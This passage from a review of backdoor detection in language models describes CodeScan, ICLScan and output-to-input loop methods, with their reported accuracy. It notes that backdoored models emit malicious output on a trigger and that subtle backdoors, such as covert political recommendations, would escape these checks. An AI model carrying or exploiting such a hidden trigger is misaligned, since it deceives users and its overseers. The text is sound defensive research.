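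Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) introduced CodeScan in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. Like BAIT, it tries every token as the start of an output. BAIT had F1 scores near zero on several code models because ordinary code is repetitive and the same security flaw can appear under different variable names. CodeScan compares the structure of the generated programs instead of their exact wording and asks a language model whether a recurring structure is insecure. Its average F1 score over 117 models was about 0.98.

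*ICLScan* puts a few examples of a second, artificial backdoor in the prompt. An infected model adopts this new behaviour more readily than a clean one. The paper reported almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured detection rates between 0% and 67% in four model families, even when they included the exact target response in the examples.

The simplest method feeds the model's output back to it as the next input. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) started with ordinary requests, such as one for a coffee recipe, and ran each chain for up to ten steps. The text tended to drift towards the fine-tuning data. Only 19% of the chains reached a backdoor, but using 20 starting prompts per model exposed five of six infected models.

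An inspector can therefore work through text alone, but all three methods require knowing what kind of harmful response to look for. In Hasan and Hossain's test, the backdoors made the model print explicitly malicious strings. A backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular political candidate would be much harder to recognise, since the recommendation could also be an ordinary answer.
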